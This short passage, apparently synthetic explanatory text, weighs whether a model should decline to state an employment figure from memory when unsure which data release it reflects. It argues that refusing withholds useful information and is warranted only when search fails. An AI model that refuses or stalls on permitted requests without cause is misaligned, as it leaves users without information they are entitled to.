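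Refusing to give a figure from memory protects the user from the outdated number and is the right choice when the model can't identify the release its figure came from. But it leaves the user to search for the figure and withholds useful information, since the model could still report that employment rose that month. If the model can search, refusing makes sense only when the search fails.

Someone who asks the same question today, with the benchmark revision over, needs only "67,000, in the February 2026 data".
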